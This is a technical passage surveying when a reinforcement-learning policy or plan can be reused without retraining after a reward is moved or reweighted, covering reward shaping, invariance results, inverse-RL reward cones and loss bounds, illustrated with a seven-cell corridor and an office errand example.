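# Reusing a reinforcement-learning policy when the reward is attached to different states: conditions for zero-shot transfer

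## Describing what has changed between two tasks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Most methods learn for only one reward, so if someone later attaches the reward to a different place or object, the agent usually has to start again, even though the environment works exactly as it did before. In zero-shot transfer, the agent attempts the new task with no further training or planning, only a small computation such as a lookup or a regression. Whether this can succeed depends on what changed, and tasks can differ in several ways that have little in common.

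### The decision problem

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a, s′) for that step, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook places the computation of reward outside the agent, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. For transfer, it also helps to separate the reward from the rest of the environment. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) does this by considering a family of MDPs that share their states, actions,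 transitions and discount factor and differ only in r.

A corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, is small enough to check everything by hand. The agent starts in cell 2 and moves one cell left or right at each step, and every move succeeds. Cells 0 and 6 are terminal goals, so the episode ends when the agent enters either one. The agent receives any reward on arrival, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

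A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for each state. "Always step left" is a policy. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with a reward received on the k-th move multiplied by γ^(k−1). Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent starts in cell 2. If reaching cell 0 gives a reward of 1, an agent that walks left gets there on its second move, so the return is 0.9. If the reward is in cell 6 instead, an agent that walks right gets there on its fourth move, so the return is 0.9³ = 0.729.

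The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return from state s under that policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same thing with the first action fixed: take a now, then follow the policy. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and its Q-function, written Q⋆, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation

Q⋆(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q⋆(s′, a′) ],

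where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Anyone who has Q⋆ can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q⋆ in each state. But r sits inside a recursion that runs through all the states, so a new reward in one cell can alter the right action many cells away.

A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as an extra input and acts to reach it. In the corridor, one such policy steps left when the goal is cell 0 and right when the goal is cell 6.

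There is also a way to store the consequences of a policy without storing any reward. Fix a policy and let P be the matrix whose entries are the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step. The t-th power of P then holds the probabilities after t steps, and the sum I + γP + γ²P² + … (I is the identity matrix) holds the expected discounted number of visits to each state from each starting state. That sum has a closed form:

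M = (I − γP)⁻¹.

Dayan (1993) introduced M as the successor representation in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* and illustrated it with a navigation task. Multiplying M by a vector of each state's expected reward on the next move gives the policy's value under any reward. For "always step left" in the corridor, the row of M for cell 2 has 1 at cell 2, 0.9 at cell 1, 0.81 at cell 0 and zeros elsewhere. The rows of P for the terminal cells are all zeros because nothing follows them. A reward of 1 in cell 0 arrives on the move out of cell 1, so the value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, as before. Some works, including *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022), start counting visits one step later, so the entry for cell 0 is 0.9 and multiplies the arrival reward directly. Either convention gives the same value, but mixing them makes the result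 wrong by a factor of γ.

M cannot find a better policy. If the reward moves from cell 0 to cell 6, M immediately gives the correct new value of "always step left", but that value is zero from every cell, which is not much help. If the agent then picks the best first action on the assumption that it will step left ever after, its choice improves only in cell 5, where a single step right reaches the goal. In cell 2, both actions still have an estimated value of zero. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) makes the general point that a new reward also changes the optimal policy, and the successor representation alone doesn't straightforwardly determine how.

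### Three ways to attach a task to an environment

People usually describe a task in terms of things like coffee, mail and desks rather than as a table of rewards. Grounding is the link between those terms and the states and actions of the environment. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a boss whose order mentions a "dax" and a "blick". An employee who knows neither word can't begin, even if the grammar of the order is clear. Researchers write this link down in three forms, which are not interchangeable.

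In *Jump Operator Planning*, a framework for tasks with several ordered subgoals, Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate (2020) define a grounding function h that maps each goal to the state-action pair at which the agent achieves it. Their grid worlds include a special action for completing a subgoal, so "coffee" might ground to being in a particular cell and performing that action. The map is one-to-one, and an "ungrounding" function maps each of these pairs back to its goal.

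A labelling function maps each state to the set of symbols that are true there, the reverse of a grounding function. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, attach the symbols to a whole step (s, a, s′) rather than to a state alone, as does *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026). Several states can carry the label "coffee", and a single state can carry two labels or none. A labelling function can therefore give two coffee machines in an office the same label, whereas a grounding function has to pick one machine or treat them as two goals. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), however, in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, use "symbol grounding" to mean a map from observations, such as camera images, to symbols, which is the opposite direction to Ringstrom and colleagues' h.

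The remaining, non-symbolic form expresses the reward as a weighted sum of features, r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w. The features φ measure properties of a step, and the weights w determine how much each feature contributes to the reward. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that any single reward fits this form trivially, with the reward itself as the only feature and a weight of 1. The form is restrictive only when one fixed set of features has to represent many different rewards.

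### One errand, three changes

Toro Icarte and colleagues use a small office, laid out as a grid, as their running example. The agent picks up coffee at one location and mail at another, delivers them to a desk, and breaks any decoration it steps on. Suppose its task is to deliver both the coffee and the mail, and it has learned to do this well.

Now the coffee machine moves. The wording of the errand and the value of coffee stay the same, but h maps "coffee" to a different cell, or equivalently, the label "coffee" belongs to a different cell. In the grid world, the coffee is a mark on the floor, so the agent can still walk wherever it could before. A real machine might block a passage, which would also change the transition probabilities. Stored policies and successor representations can then be wrong for reasons unrelated to reward.

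The reward can also change because coffee now matters more than mail, even though both are where they were before. If one feature equals 1 on a step that collects coffee and another equals 1 on a step that collects mail, the weights change from (1, 1) to, say, (3, 1). An agent that already picked up the coffee first may have no reason to change its behavior. One that went for the mail first because it was slightly nearer might now have a reason to get the coffee first.

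Or the mail must now come first. This alters neither the places nor the prices. What's new is that coffee counts only if the agent already holds the mail, so two visits to the same machine can earn different rewards. A map between cells and symbols can't express that on its own, and neither can new weights on the two features above. The task description needs memory. Ringstrom and colleagues keep one bit for each subgoal, which records whether the agent has completed it. Coffee, mail and desk make 2³ = 8 possible records, and each of them combines with every cell of the office to make a larger state. A reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks progress through a task, does the same job. On the larger states the reward depends only on the present again, and the problem is once more an MDP. (Even the original errand needs a little of this memory, or the agent could earn the coffee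 reward over and over by stepping off the cell and back on.)

Whether moving the coffee machine belongs to the same form of grounding as a change in prices depends on the choice of features. Suppose the designer uses one feature per cell, equal to 1 when the agent arrives there. Moving the machine then changes the weights, because the new cell takes the old cell's weight and the old cell's weight drops to zero. If the feature is instead "collects coffee", the same move changes φ and leaves the weights alone. A guarantee that holds for any weights therefore covers the moved machine under the first description but not the second. The first description is more permissive but larger, since an office with a thousand cells needs a thousand weights.

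### What the agent can carry over

"The policy transferred" can mean at least three things.

In the simplest kind of reuse, the agent keeps the same map from states to actions and still does well. In the corridor, "always step left" still works if the reward at cell 0 rises from 1 to 2, but it fails completely if the reward moves to cell 6.

A high-level plan can stay the same even when the actions that carry it out change. In the framework of Ringstrom and colleagues, each step of the plan points to a stored goal-conditioned policy that reaches one subgoal. When the coffee machine moves, the step "coffee" points to the stored policy for the new cell, and the plan "coffee, mail, desk" doesn't change, though the agent may now step in a different direction in nearly every cell of the office. Ringstrom and colleagues call this ability to redirect the steps remappability. It requires the agent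 to already have a stored policy for every cell where the machine could end up. Remappability doesn't guarantee that the old order of subgoals is still the best one. That is a separate property, called grounding invariance, which has its own conditions.

In the corridor, for example, the plan "go to the rewarded goal" still works after the reward moves from cell 0 to cell 6, because its one step now calls the stored policy for cell 6, and the agent collects 0.729. Whether "the policy" has changed depends partly on what the term means. If the agent stores both behaviours in one goal-conditioned policy, the stored function is the same and only its input differs, yet the agent steps right in every cell where it used to step left.

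An agent with a library of behaviours, or a general representation that compresses many of them, can produce a new policy when the reward arrives, without needing the old map or the old plan. Touati and colleagues observe that, in principle, one could always list all possible rewards up to some precision and learn the optimal policy for each in advance, but this is impractical. A usable method, such as successor features, has to exploit the relations between tasks. For instance, learning to go from a to c is not independent of learning to go from a to b and from b to c. According to *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), most zero-shot methods encode the reward, in practice a sample of states with their rewards, as a vector z, and then execute a policy that takes z as input.

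The three approaches have different prerequisites. Keeping the map requires only that the optimal actions have not changed, which can be proved or left to chance. Remapping a plan requires stored policies for the new subgoals. A general representation requires training on a broad range of behaviours before anyone knows the task, and some assurance that it can represent the new reward.

### How much the agent may compute

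Looking up a pointer is clearly not optimisation, and retraining a network clearly is. In between, researchers draw the line in different places.

Touati and colleagues require the agent to produce a good policy "via only elementary computations without any further planning or learning". They call the method truly zero-shot if the agent receives the new reward as an explicit function, such as 1 at a known goal and 0 elsewhere. They call it few-shot but zero-planning if the agent receives a modest number of states with their rewards and has to estimate the rest, for example by regressing the rewards on the features. Most of the later literature uses "zero-shot" for both.

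Di Ventura and colleagues rule out parameter updates and explicit planning because each can produce a policy that the stored representation did not already contain. They also rule out "substantial computation", but note that nobody has specified an upper bound on it. As a reference point, they propose instant extraction, which a method has if the computation needed to obtain the new policy does not grow with the number of behaviours in the representation. Fourteen of the sixteen methods they list qualify. The exceptions are generalised policy improvement, which in each state compares the actions by their value under every stored policy, and the proto successor measure, which solves a constrained linear programme to find the policy it needs. They do not exclude these two. Such a search only selects among behaviours that the agent already has, and they say it is unclear at what point it stops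 being zero-shot.

Other works are more permissive still:

- *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) searches among its learned policies at test time and calls the result zero-shot.
- *ABI* (2026) leaves the policies frozen but steers them at test time, either by choosing among candidate actions or by taking gradient steps.
- *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) counts learned world models (predictors of what each action leads to) as a route to zero-shot reinforcement learning when a planning algorithm goes with them. Both Touati and colleagues and Di Ventura and colleagues exclude exactly that.

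"Zero-shot" also has an older and quite different meaning. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use it to mean that a policy is tested in environments it never trained in, such as new levels of a game, with no extra training in them and no data from them. A strict reading of the ban on data would exclude even a few sample rewards from the new task. Most work on this kind of generalisation varies the environment and keeps the reward rule fixed, and Kirk and colleagues name variation in the reward function as a setting that needs more benchmarks.

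None of these distinctions depends on elapsed time. On a 20-by-20 grid, Ringstrom and colleagues recomputed the optimal plan for nine relocated subgoals in about two milliseconds, with all the low-level policies already stored. The stricter definitions exclude this from zero-shot transfer because it is planning, but they allow a regression over a large file of sample rewards, which could easily take longer. Excluding planning makes sense as a test of what the agent had learned before the task changed, but someone operating a robot may care more about how quickly it can adapt.

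## Deciding whether the old policy is still optimal

The simplest way to reuse a policy is to leave it unchanged, which loses no performance if the policy is still optimal under the new reward. A few kinds of reward change keep it optimal in any environment, so we can identify them without knowing the transition probabilities. Moving the goal to a different state is seldom one of these changes, so the old policy usually has to be checked against the particular environment.

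### Changes that are harmless in any environment

The simplest change that keeps the old policy optimal is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. This scales every policy's return by the same factor, so the policy with the highest return stays the same.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious reward change that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proposed it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* as a safe way to give a learning agent hints. Careless hints can change what the agent ends up doing. Klassen's (2016) slides on that work, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a bicycle-riding agent that Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded for riding towards a goal but did not punish for riding away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because part of every lap was towards the goal.

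A potential is a function Φ that gives each state a number. Shaping adds the following amount to the reward for a step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Riding towards the goal now earns a bonus, and riding away costs one. To see what this does to a whole path s₀, s₁, …, s_N, add up the extra rewards with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))].

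The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on down the line. Only the two ends of this telescoping sum survive:

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't affect because it doesn't choose its starting state. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount. Shaping turns Q(s, a) into Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which shifts the values of all actions in a state equally and preserves their order. Klassen points out that this holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays exactly as close to optimal as it was.

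The corridor from the previous section gives a numerical example of the cancellation. Let Φ equal the cell number in cells 1 to 5 and zero in the terminal cells 0 and 6, with γ = 0.9. An agent that walks left from cell 2 collects extra rewards of −1.1 and −1, which come to −2 after discounting. An agent that walks right collects 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and −5, which also come to −2 after discounting, so both totals equal −Φ(2).

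Shaping can even move a reward from one cell to another, in a limited sense. Suppose cell 0 gives a reward of 1, and let Φ be 1 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere. The agent now receives 0.9 when it enters cell 1 and nothing when it goes on to cell 0, because the shaping term of −1 cancels the reward of 1. The reward has moved one cell to the right and "always left" is still optimal, but only because an agent that turns round in cell 1 receives −1 when it leaves.

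Potential-based shaping doesn't cover moving the reward from cell 0 to cell 6, though it does cover hints and changes in when the reward is given. The move lowers the return of the leftward walk from cell 2 by 0.9 and raises that of the rightward walk by 0.729, whereas shaping would change both by the same amount.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if an added reward does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then adding it changes the optimal policies for some choice of transition probabilities and original reward. Only additions of this form are therefore safe for someone who knows nothing about the environment. Their proof lets any state lead to any other, but most people know more than that about their environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) points out that a designer may know that the environment is a grid and be unsure only about where the walls are or how noisy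 the moves are. It proves that bounded potential shaping is still the only safe addition under this kind of partial knowledge, provided that wherever a state could lead to two different successors, different actions could lead to them.

Their framework also gives a check that doesn't require a potential. Under shaping, any two two-step routes with the same start and end have the same total discounted extra reward. In an office grid where every visit to the coffee machine gives a reward of 1, moving the machine fails this check, so the move is not a shaping. From a cell next to the machine's new location, stepping there and back gives an extra reward of 1, while stepping onto an ordinary neighbouring cell and back gives no extra reward.

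### When episodes end

If the episode stops at s_N, the telescoping sum leaves the term γ^N Φ(s_N), and the agent can often influence where it stops. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two terminal states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, entering them yields 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the zero-reward state when γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

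The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including where a time limit cuts it off. This is why cell 6 in the corridor had a potential of zero. A potential of 6 would have added 0.9⁴ × 6 = 3.94 to the return from walking right, far more than any reward in the task. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward on the last step, but this doesn't work, because a difference in potential between the cells just before the two terminal states causes the same problem.

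In a task that never ends, a constant penalty c at every step doesn't change which policy is optimal, because it lowers every policy's return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). Such a penalty is potential shaping with the same potential Φ = c/(1 − γ) in every state, since γΦ − Φ = −c. But if the task can end, the potential has to drop to zero at the end, so the last step's penalty would have to be c/(1 − γ) for this to remain potential shaping. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that is 1 instead of 0.1. An ordinary step penalty is still c on the last step, so an agent that finishes sooner is penalized less in total.

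Take the corridor without discounting (γ = 1), with a reward of 1 on the left and 1.5 on the right. From cell 2, the left goal is two moves away and the right goal four, so with a step cost of c the agent nets 1 − 2c or 1.5 − 4c. The right goal is better until c reaches 0.25, and the left goal is better after that. At c = 0.1 the figures are 0.8 and 1.1, and at c = 0.3 they are 0.4 and 0.3. A constant bonus is worse still, because the agent can pace up and down for ever and never enter a goal at all. (A constant added to every distance between subgoals is harmless if all plans have the same number of legs, since each plan then pays it equally often.)

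### How the guarantees differ in scope

Two theorems about "preserving the optimal policy" can promise quite different things, so the wording repays some attention.

Scaling or shaping the reward keeps the old policy optimal under any transition probabilities, but many more changes do so only under one particular set. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies these changes for a fixed environment. The paper studies how much an observer can learn about a reward from behaviour, but a designer can use the same classification to determine which new rewards leave the old policy optimal.

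Skalse and colleagues define a class of reward changes called S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their expectation. Suppose an action leads to either of two cells with probability ½, and each gives a reward of 1. Changing the rewards to 2 for the first cell and 0 for the second changes no Q-value. If the floor later becomes more slippery and the first cell's probability rises to 0.9, the action's expected reward is 1 under the old rewards and 1.8 under the new ones. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between two environments, a redistribution that has no effect in one can produce any expected reward in the other.

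Their widest class, optimality-preserving transformations, contains every change that keeps exactly the same best actions in every state. A new reward r₂ belongs to it if some function Ψ of the states satisfies

E[ r₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. Ψ then turns out to be the optimal value function of the new task. The condition is exact, but it is no shortcut unless someone can guess Ψ.

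| Change to the reward | Keeps the set of optimal policies | Keeps the entropy-regularised policy | Needs these transition probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | yes | yes | no |
| Multiplication by a positive number | yes | no | no |
| S′-redistribution | yes | yes | yes |
| Optimality-preserving transformation | yes | not in general | yes |
| Any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero | not in general | not in general | – |

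In the last row, the optimal policy can change even though the ranking of the rewards stays the same. Suppose the left goal in the discounted corridor has a reward of 1 and the right goal has a reward of 1.2. From cell 2 these are worth 0.9 and 0.875, so the agent should go left. Squaring the rewards gives 1 and 1.44, which keeps their order, but from cell 2 the right goal is now worth 1.05 and the left goal is still worth 0.9, so the agent should go right.

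The column on entropy regularisation covers policies produced by the many current algorithms that give the agent a bonus for keeping its actions random. Every action keeps some probability under these policies, and the probabilities depend on how far apart the Q-values are. Similarly, a Boltzmann-rational policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ⋆(s, a)), where a larger β means less randomness. With a reward of 1 in cell 0, none in cell 6 and β = 10, a Boltzmann-rational policy steps left from cell 2 with a probability of 0.85. Doubling the reward raises this to 0.97. Skalse and colleagues proved that only shaping and S′-redistribution leave either kind of policy unchanged. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, characterises all the rewards that lead to a given regularised policy, and the only freedom is a choice of one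 number per state. A small new reward in cell 6 therefore shifts the regularised probabilities a little, even though "always left" remains optimal in the ordinary sense.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) shows that, after an arbitrary change of reward, the new regularised Q-function equals the old one plus a correction. The correction is the solution to another regularised task, where the reward is the new reward minus the old one and the agent's default behaviour is the old policy. Reusing the old solution in this way can speed up learning, but it isn't zero-shot transfer because the agent still has to learn the correction.

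It also matters whether a theorem guarantees that the whole set of optimal policies is unchanged or only that the stored policy is still optimal. If the new reward is zero everywhere, the old policy is still optimal, but so is every other policy, including those that were bad under the old reward. Ties under the old reward can make the stored policy fail. If both ends of the corridor give a reward of 1, an agent in cell 3 can go either way, but a stored policy records only one of these directions. If the reward at the right end then rises to 1.1, the stored policy is still optimal in cell 3 only if the recorded direction is right. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a policy that gives every optimal action some probability, though they acknowledge that this assumption may be demanding.

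A policy can be optimal from the usual starting state without being optimal from every state. It can stay optimal from that starting state even if rewards change a good deal in states it never visits, as long as they don't become high enough to justify a detour.

### Reusing the policy after relabelling

An old policy that fails after the reward moves can become optimal again once its states and actions are relabeled. When the reward of 1 moves from cell 0 to cell 6, replacing each cell s with cell 6 − s and swapping "left" and "right" turns the old task into the new one. The agent in cell 2 looks up the old policy's action in cell 4, which is "left", and steps right. Its return is 0.729, the same as the old policy earned from cell 4.

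This is a symmetry of the environment. An MDP homomorphism is a more general kind of relabelling that can also merge several states into one. It consists of a map f from the states of the new task to those of the old, and for each state s a map g_s from the new actions onto the old ones. With the same discount factor in both tasks, two conditions have to hold for every s and a:

- The expected reward for a in s equals the old expected reward for g_s(a) in f(s).
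- For each old state x, the probability that g_s(a) leads from f(s) to x equals the total probability that a leads from s to any of the states that f maps to x.

The Bellman optimality equations of the two tasks then match term by term, so Q⋆(s, a) in the new task equals the old Q⋆(f(s), g_s(a)). To act in state s, the agent finds the old policy's action in f(s) and takes any action that g_s maps to it. For example, suppose the new office has a light that can be on or off but affects neither movement nor reward. Then f can map states that differ only in the light to the same old state, and a policy from an office without a light still works.

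The conditions require the two tasks to match in everything except names. Moving a coffee machine to the opposite side of an office creates a mirror image only if the walls, mail, desk and decorations are also symmetrical or move with it. One slippery cell near one end of the corridor would break its symmetry.

The starting state also matters. Suppose the old corridor gave a reward of 1 on the left and 1.1 on the right. "Always left" was then optimal from cell 2, with a discounted return of 0.9 against 0.802 for going right, and an agent that always started there had no reason to learn anything else. If the two rewards change places, the relabelled policy walks right from cell 2 for a return of 0.729, although going left would give 0.99. The relabelling is correct, but cell 2 corresponds to the old cell 4, where "always left" was never optimal. Reuse by symmetry therefore needs a policy that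 is optimal from the mirrored start. Someone also has to supply the map, because searching for one takes more computation than a lookup.

### Testing one policy in one environment

If no general theorem covers the change but the transition probabilities are known, the old policy π can be tested directly. First compute its value function V^π under the new reward. With the successor representation M already in storage, this takes one multiplication. Then compute its Q-function, Q^π(s, a), for every state and action. The old policy is optimal from every state exactly when no action improves on it anywhere:

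Q^π(s, a) ≤ V^π(s) for all s and a.

The advantage of action a in state s is A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* defines the rewards that fit a given policy as those under which no advantage is positive.

Checking single deviations from π is enough to tell whether it is still optimal, even though another policy could deviate at every step. With V^π as the shaping potential, the expected reward for taking a in s becomes A^π(s, a). The potential terms telescope over an episode, leaving only V^π(s₀), because V^π is zero in terminal states. Any other policy's expected return from s₀ therefore equals V^π(s₀) plus the expected discounted sum of the advantages of the actions it takes. If no action has a positive advantage in any state, no policy can achieve a higher expected return than π.

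We now set the left goal's reward in the discounted corridor to 1 and test whether "always left" is still optimal as the right goal's reward grows. The middle columns of the table use a right reward of 1.5. For each cell, the last column gives the largest right reward at which walking left is still optimal.

| Cell | Always left | One step right, then left | Always right | Left is best up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
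| 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.984 | 1.524 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 1.094 | 1.235 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 1.215 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 1.35 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.656 |

"Always left" is optimal from every cell if the right reward is at most 0.656, and from cell 2 if it is at most 1.235. If the right reward is 1.5, an agent starting in cell 2 loses 1.094 − 0.9 = 0.194 in return by keeping the old policy.

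Checking only cell 2 does not reveal that the old policy is no longer optimal. One step right followed by the old policy gives 0.729, which is worse than the 0.9 from following the old policy throughout. Cells 1, 3 and 4 also pass the check. Only cell 5 fails, and an agent that starts in cell 2 and walks left never visits it, so the agent's record of its own behaviour would not show the problem. The discounted advantages along the walk to the right are −0.1710, −0.1385, −0.1122 and +0.6152. They sum to 0.1935, so the gain at the last step outweighs the three earlier losses.

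The test can also fail when the old policy is still optimal from the agent's starting state. With a right reward of 1, cell 5 fails the test, but walking left is still optimal from cell 2. A failure proves only that the old policy is no longer optimal from the state that fails. Checking optimality from a fixed start requires comparing whole policies. A policy's occupancy measure d lists its expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair from that start, so its return is r · d. The old policy is optimal from the start if r · (d_old − d) ≥ 0 for the occupancy measure d of every other policy.

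### The cone of rewards that pass

Both tests consist of linear inequalities in the reward, with zero on one side. If two rewards satisfy them, so does their sum, and so does any positive multiple of either. For a fixed policy and fixed dynamics, the rewards that pass therefore form a convex cone. Ng and Russell characterised this set in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, because they wanted to infer an unknown reward from the behaviour of an expert. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive their condition for rewards that depend only on the current state:

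(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every alternative action a.

P_π holds the transition probabilities under the old policy, P_a holds those under action a, and the inverse is the successor representation. The immediate reward drops out because it is the same for all actions. Zhu and colleagues note that any constant reward passes this test. This agrees with the earlier result on step costs because episodes in their model never end.

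*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the set of rewards for which the old policy is optimal from a fixed start. This set is the normal cone to the set of achievable occupancy measures at the old policy's measure. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) proves that this set of rewards is still a closed convex cone when states and actions are continuous.

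In the corridor, let L be the left reward and R the right reward. "Always left" is optimal from every cell when L ≥ 0 and R ≤ 0.656L, so its cone is a wedge in the (L, R) plane. If L were negative, the agent would do better never to finish. If the agent starts only from cell 2, the wedge widens to R ≤ 1.235L. "Always right" is optimal from every cell when R ≥ 0 and L ≤ 0.656R. The two wedges for all starting cells meet only at L = R = 0, so no other reward makes both policies optimal from every cell. For rewards between these wedges, the agent should go left from some cells and right from others.

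Zhu and colleagues faced the same problem in a 48-by-48 grid where a reward jumps to a random cell each time the agent collects it. An agent that chases this reward follows conflicting policies over time, so a single reward fitted to all its behaviour is likely to be zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues split the record of its behaviour at each jump and fit a separate reward to each piece.

The cone lets a designer approve many rewards at once. If the old policy is optimal for two rewards, it is also optimal for every combination of them with non-negative weights. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the inequalities are linear in the weights, so the weights for which the policy stays optimal also form a cone. In the office example, a designer could calculate in advance how far the reward for coffee can rise relative to the reward for mail before the agent has to change its route.

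Inside the cone, all the inequalities for alternative actions are strict, so the old policy stays optimal under any small enough change of reward. On the boundary, an alternative action ties with the old policy's action. At R = 0.656L, for example, an agent in cell 5 gets the same return from going left or right, so "always left" is still optimal but no longer the only optimal policy.

### How much the old policy can lose

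Sometimes only the size of the reward change is known. If no single reward changes by more than ε, the return of any fixed policy changes by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

The optimal values obey the same bound. Let D be the largest difference between the old and new optimal Q-values. In the Bellman optimality equation, the immediate rewards differ by at most ε and the discounted next-state values by at most γD, because the maxima of two functions can't differ by more than the functions themselves do. So D ≤ ε + γD, which gives D ≤ ε/(1 − γ). *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives this proof, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the bounds for a fixed policy and for the optimal one together.

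Combining them bounds the loss from keeping the old policy. The new optimum is at most ε/(1 − γ) above the old one. The old policy attained the old optimum, and under the new reward it falls at most ε/(1 − γ) below it. Hence

loss ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

No smaller bound works in general. In a problem with one state and two actions that both give reward 0, the old policy may have chosen either action arbitrarily. If the reward for that action changes to −ε and the reward for the other changes to ε, an agent that keeps the old policy loses 2ε on every step.

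In the corridor, raising the right reward from 0 to 1.5 gives ε = 1.5, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is 2 × 1.5/0.1 = 30. The actual loss is only 0.194 from cell 2 and 0.844 from cell 5, the worst cell. The bound is much larger because it allows for a reward change on every step, in opposite directions for the two policies. In the corridor, a policy collects the new reward at most once, and "always left" never collects it.

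Knowing where the reward changed lets us bound the loss from keeping the old policy. No policy can get from cell 2 to cell 6 in fewer than four moves, so the change can add at most 0.729 × 1.5 = 1.094 to any return from cell 2, and the loss can't exceed that. To collect this reward, the agent has to give up the 0.9 it would have earned on the left, so the exact loss is 1.094 − 0.9 = 0.194. An agent with several stored policies may lose even less, since only one of them has to suit the new reward.

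The bound can also be large when the old policy is still optimal. If only the left reward changes, from 1 to 2, then ε = 1 and the bound is 20, although the loss is zero. It therefore makes sense to remove differences in scale and shaping before measuring ε. For shaping, Jenner and colleagues show how to choose one representative from each family of rewards that differ only by potential shaping, so that the distance between any two rewards in the same family is zero.

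A similar argument can show that no action changes. The action gap of a state is the difference in Q⋆ between its best and second-best actions. If the gap exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ), the best action stays the best. Small perturbations can therefore alter the policy only in states with small gaps, as *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also concludes. *IncentRL* (2026) needs only half as large a gap because it considers a penalty that can lower returns but never raise them. The same reasoning applies to a pure bonus, such as the new reward in cell 6.

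With a reward of 1 on the left and none on the right, the smallest gap in the corridor is 0.139, in cell 4. The one-sided test therefore accepts a right reward of up to about 0.0139. The direct test accepted everything up to 0.656, about 47 times as much, but it requires knowing the transition probabilities.

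## Reusing a plan when its subgoals move

Moving a goal usually makes the policy that leads to it useless, but a plan that visits several goals, like the office errand, may still work. Ringstrom and colleagues worked out the conditions for grounding invariance, which means that the old order of visits stays optimal. (They revised the paper in 2025 and renamed it *Goal Kernel Planning*.) The conditions follow from how they compute the plan. They first build a library of shortest-path policies, then reduce each policy to a jump from its start to its end, and plan over the jumps.

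### Shortest paths from a linear equation

The Bellman optimality equation contains a maximum over actions, so linear algebra can't solve it directly. Ringstrom and colleagues avoid the maximum by starting from Todorov's linearly solvable MDP. There the agent has a default way of moving, p(x′ | x), such as a random walk. It may replace p with any other distribution u over next states, but it pays for the difference. If q(x) is the cost of being in state x, the lowest expected total cost from x is

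v(x) = min over u of { q(x) + KL(u ‖ p) + E[v(x′)] }.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(u/p) under u. It is zero if the agent follows its default and infinite if the agent makes a move the default never makes.

Now define the desirability of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)). It is 1 at a goal with no cost and 0 where the agent can never reach the goal. The last two terms of the equation combine into the average of log(u/(pz)) under u, which is smallest when u is proportional to pz:

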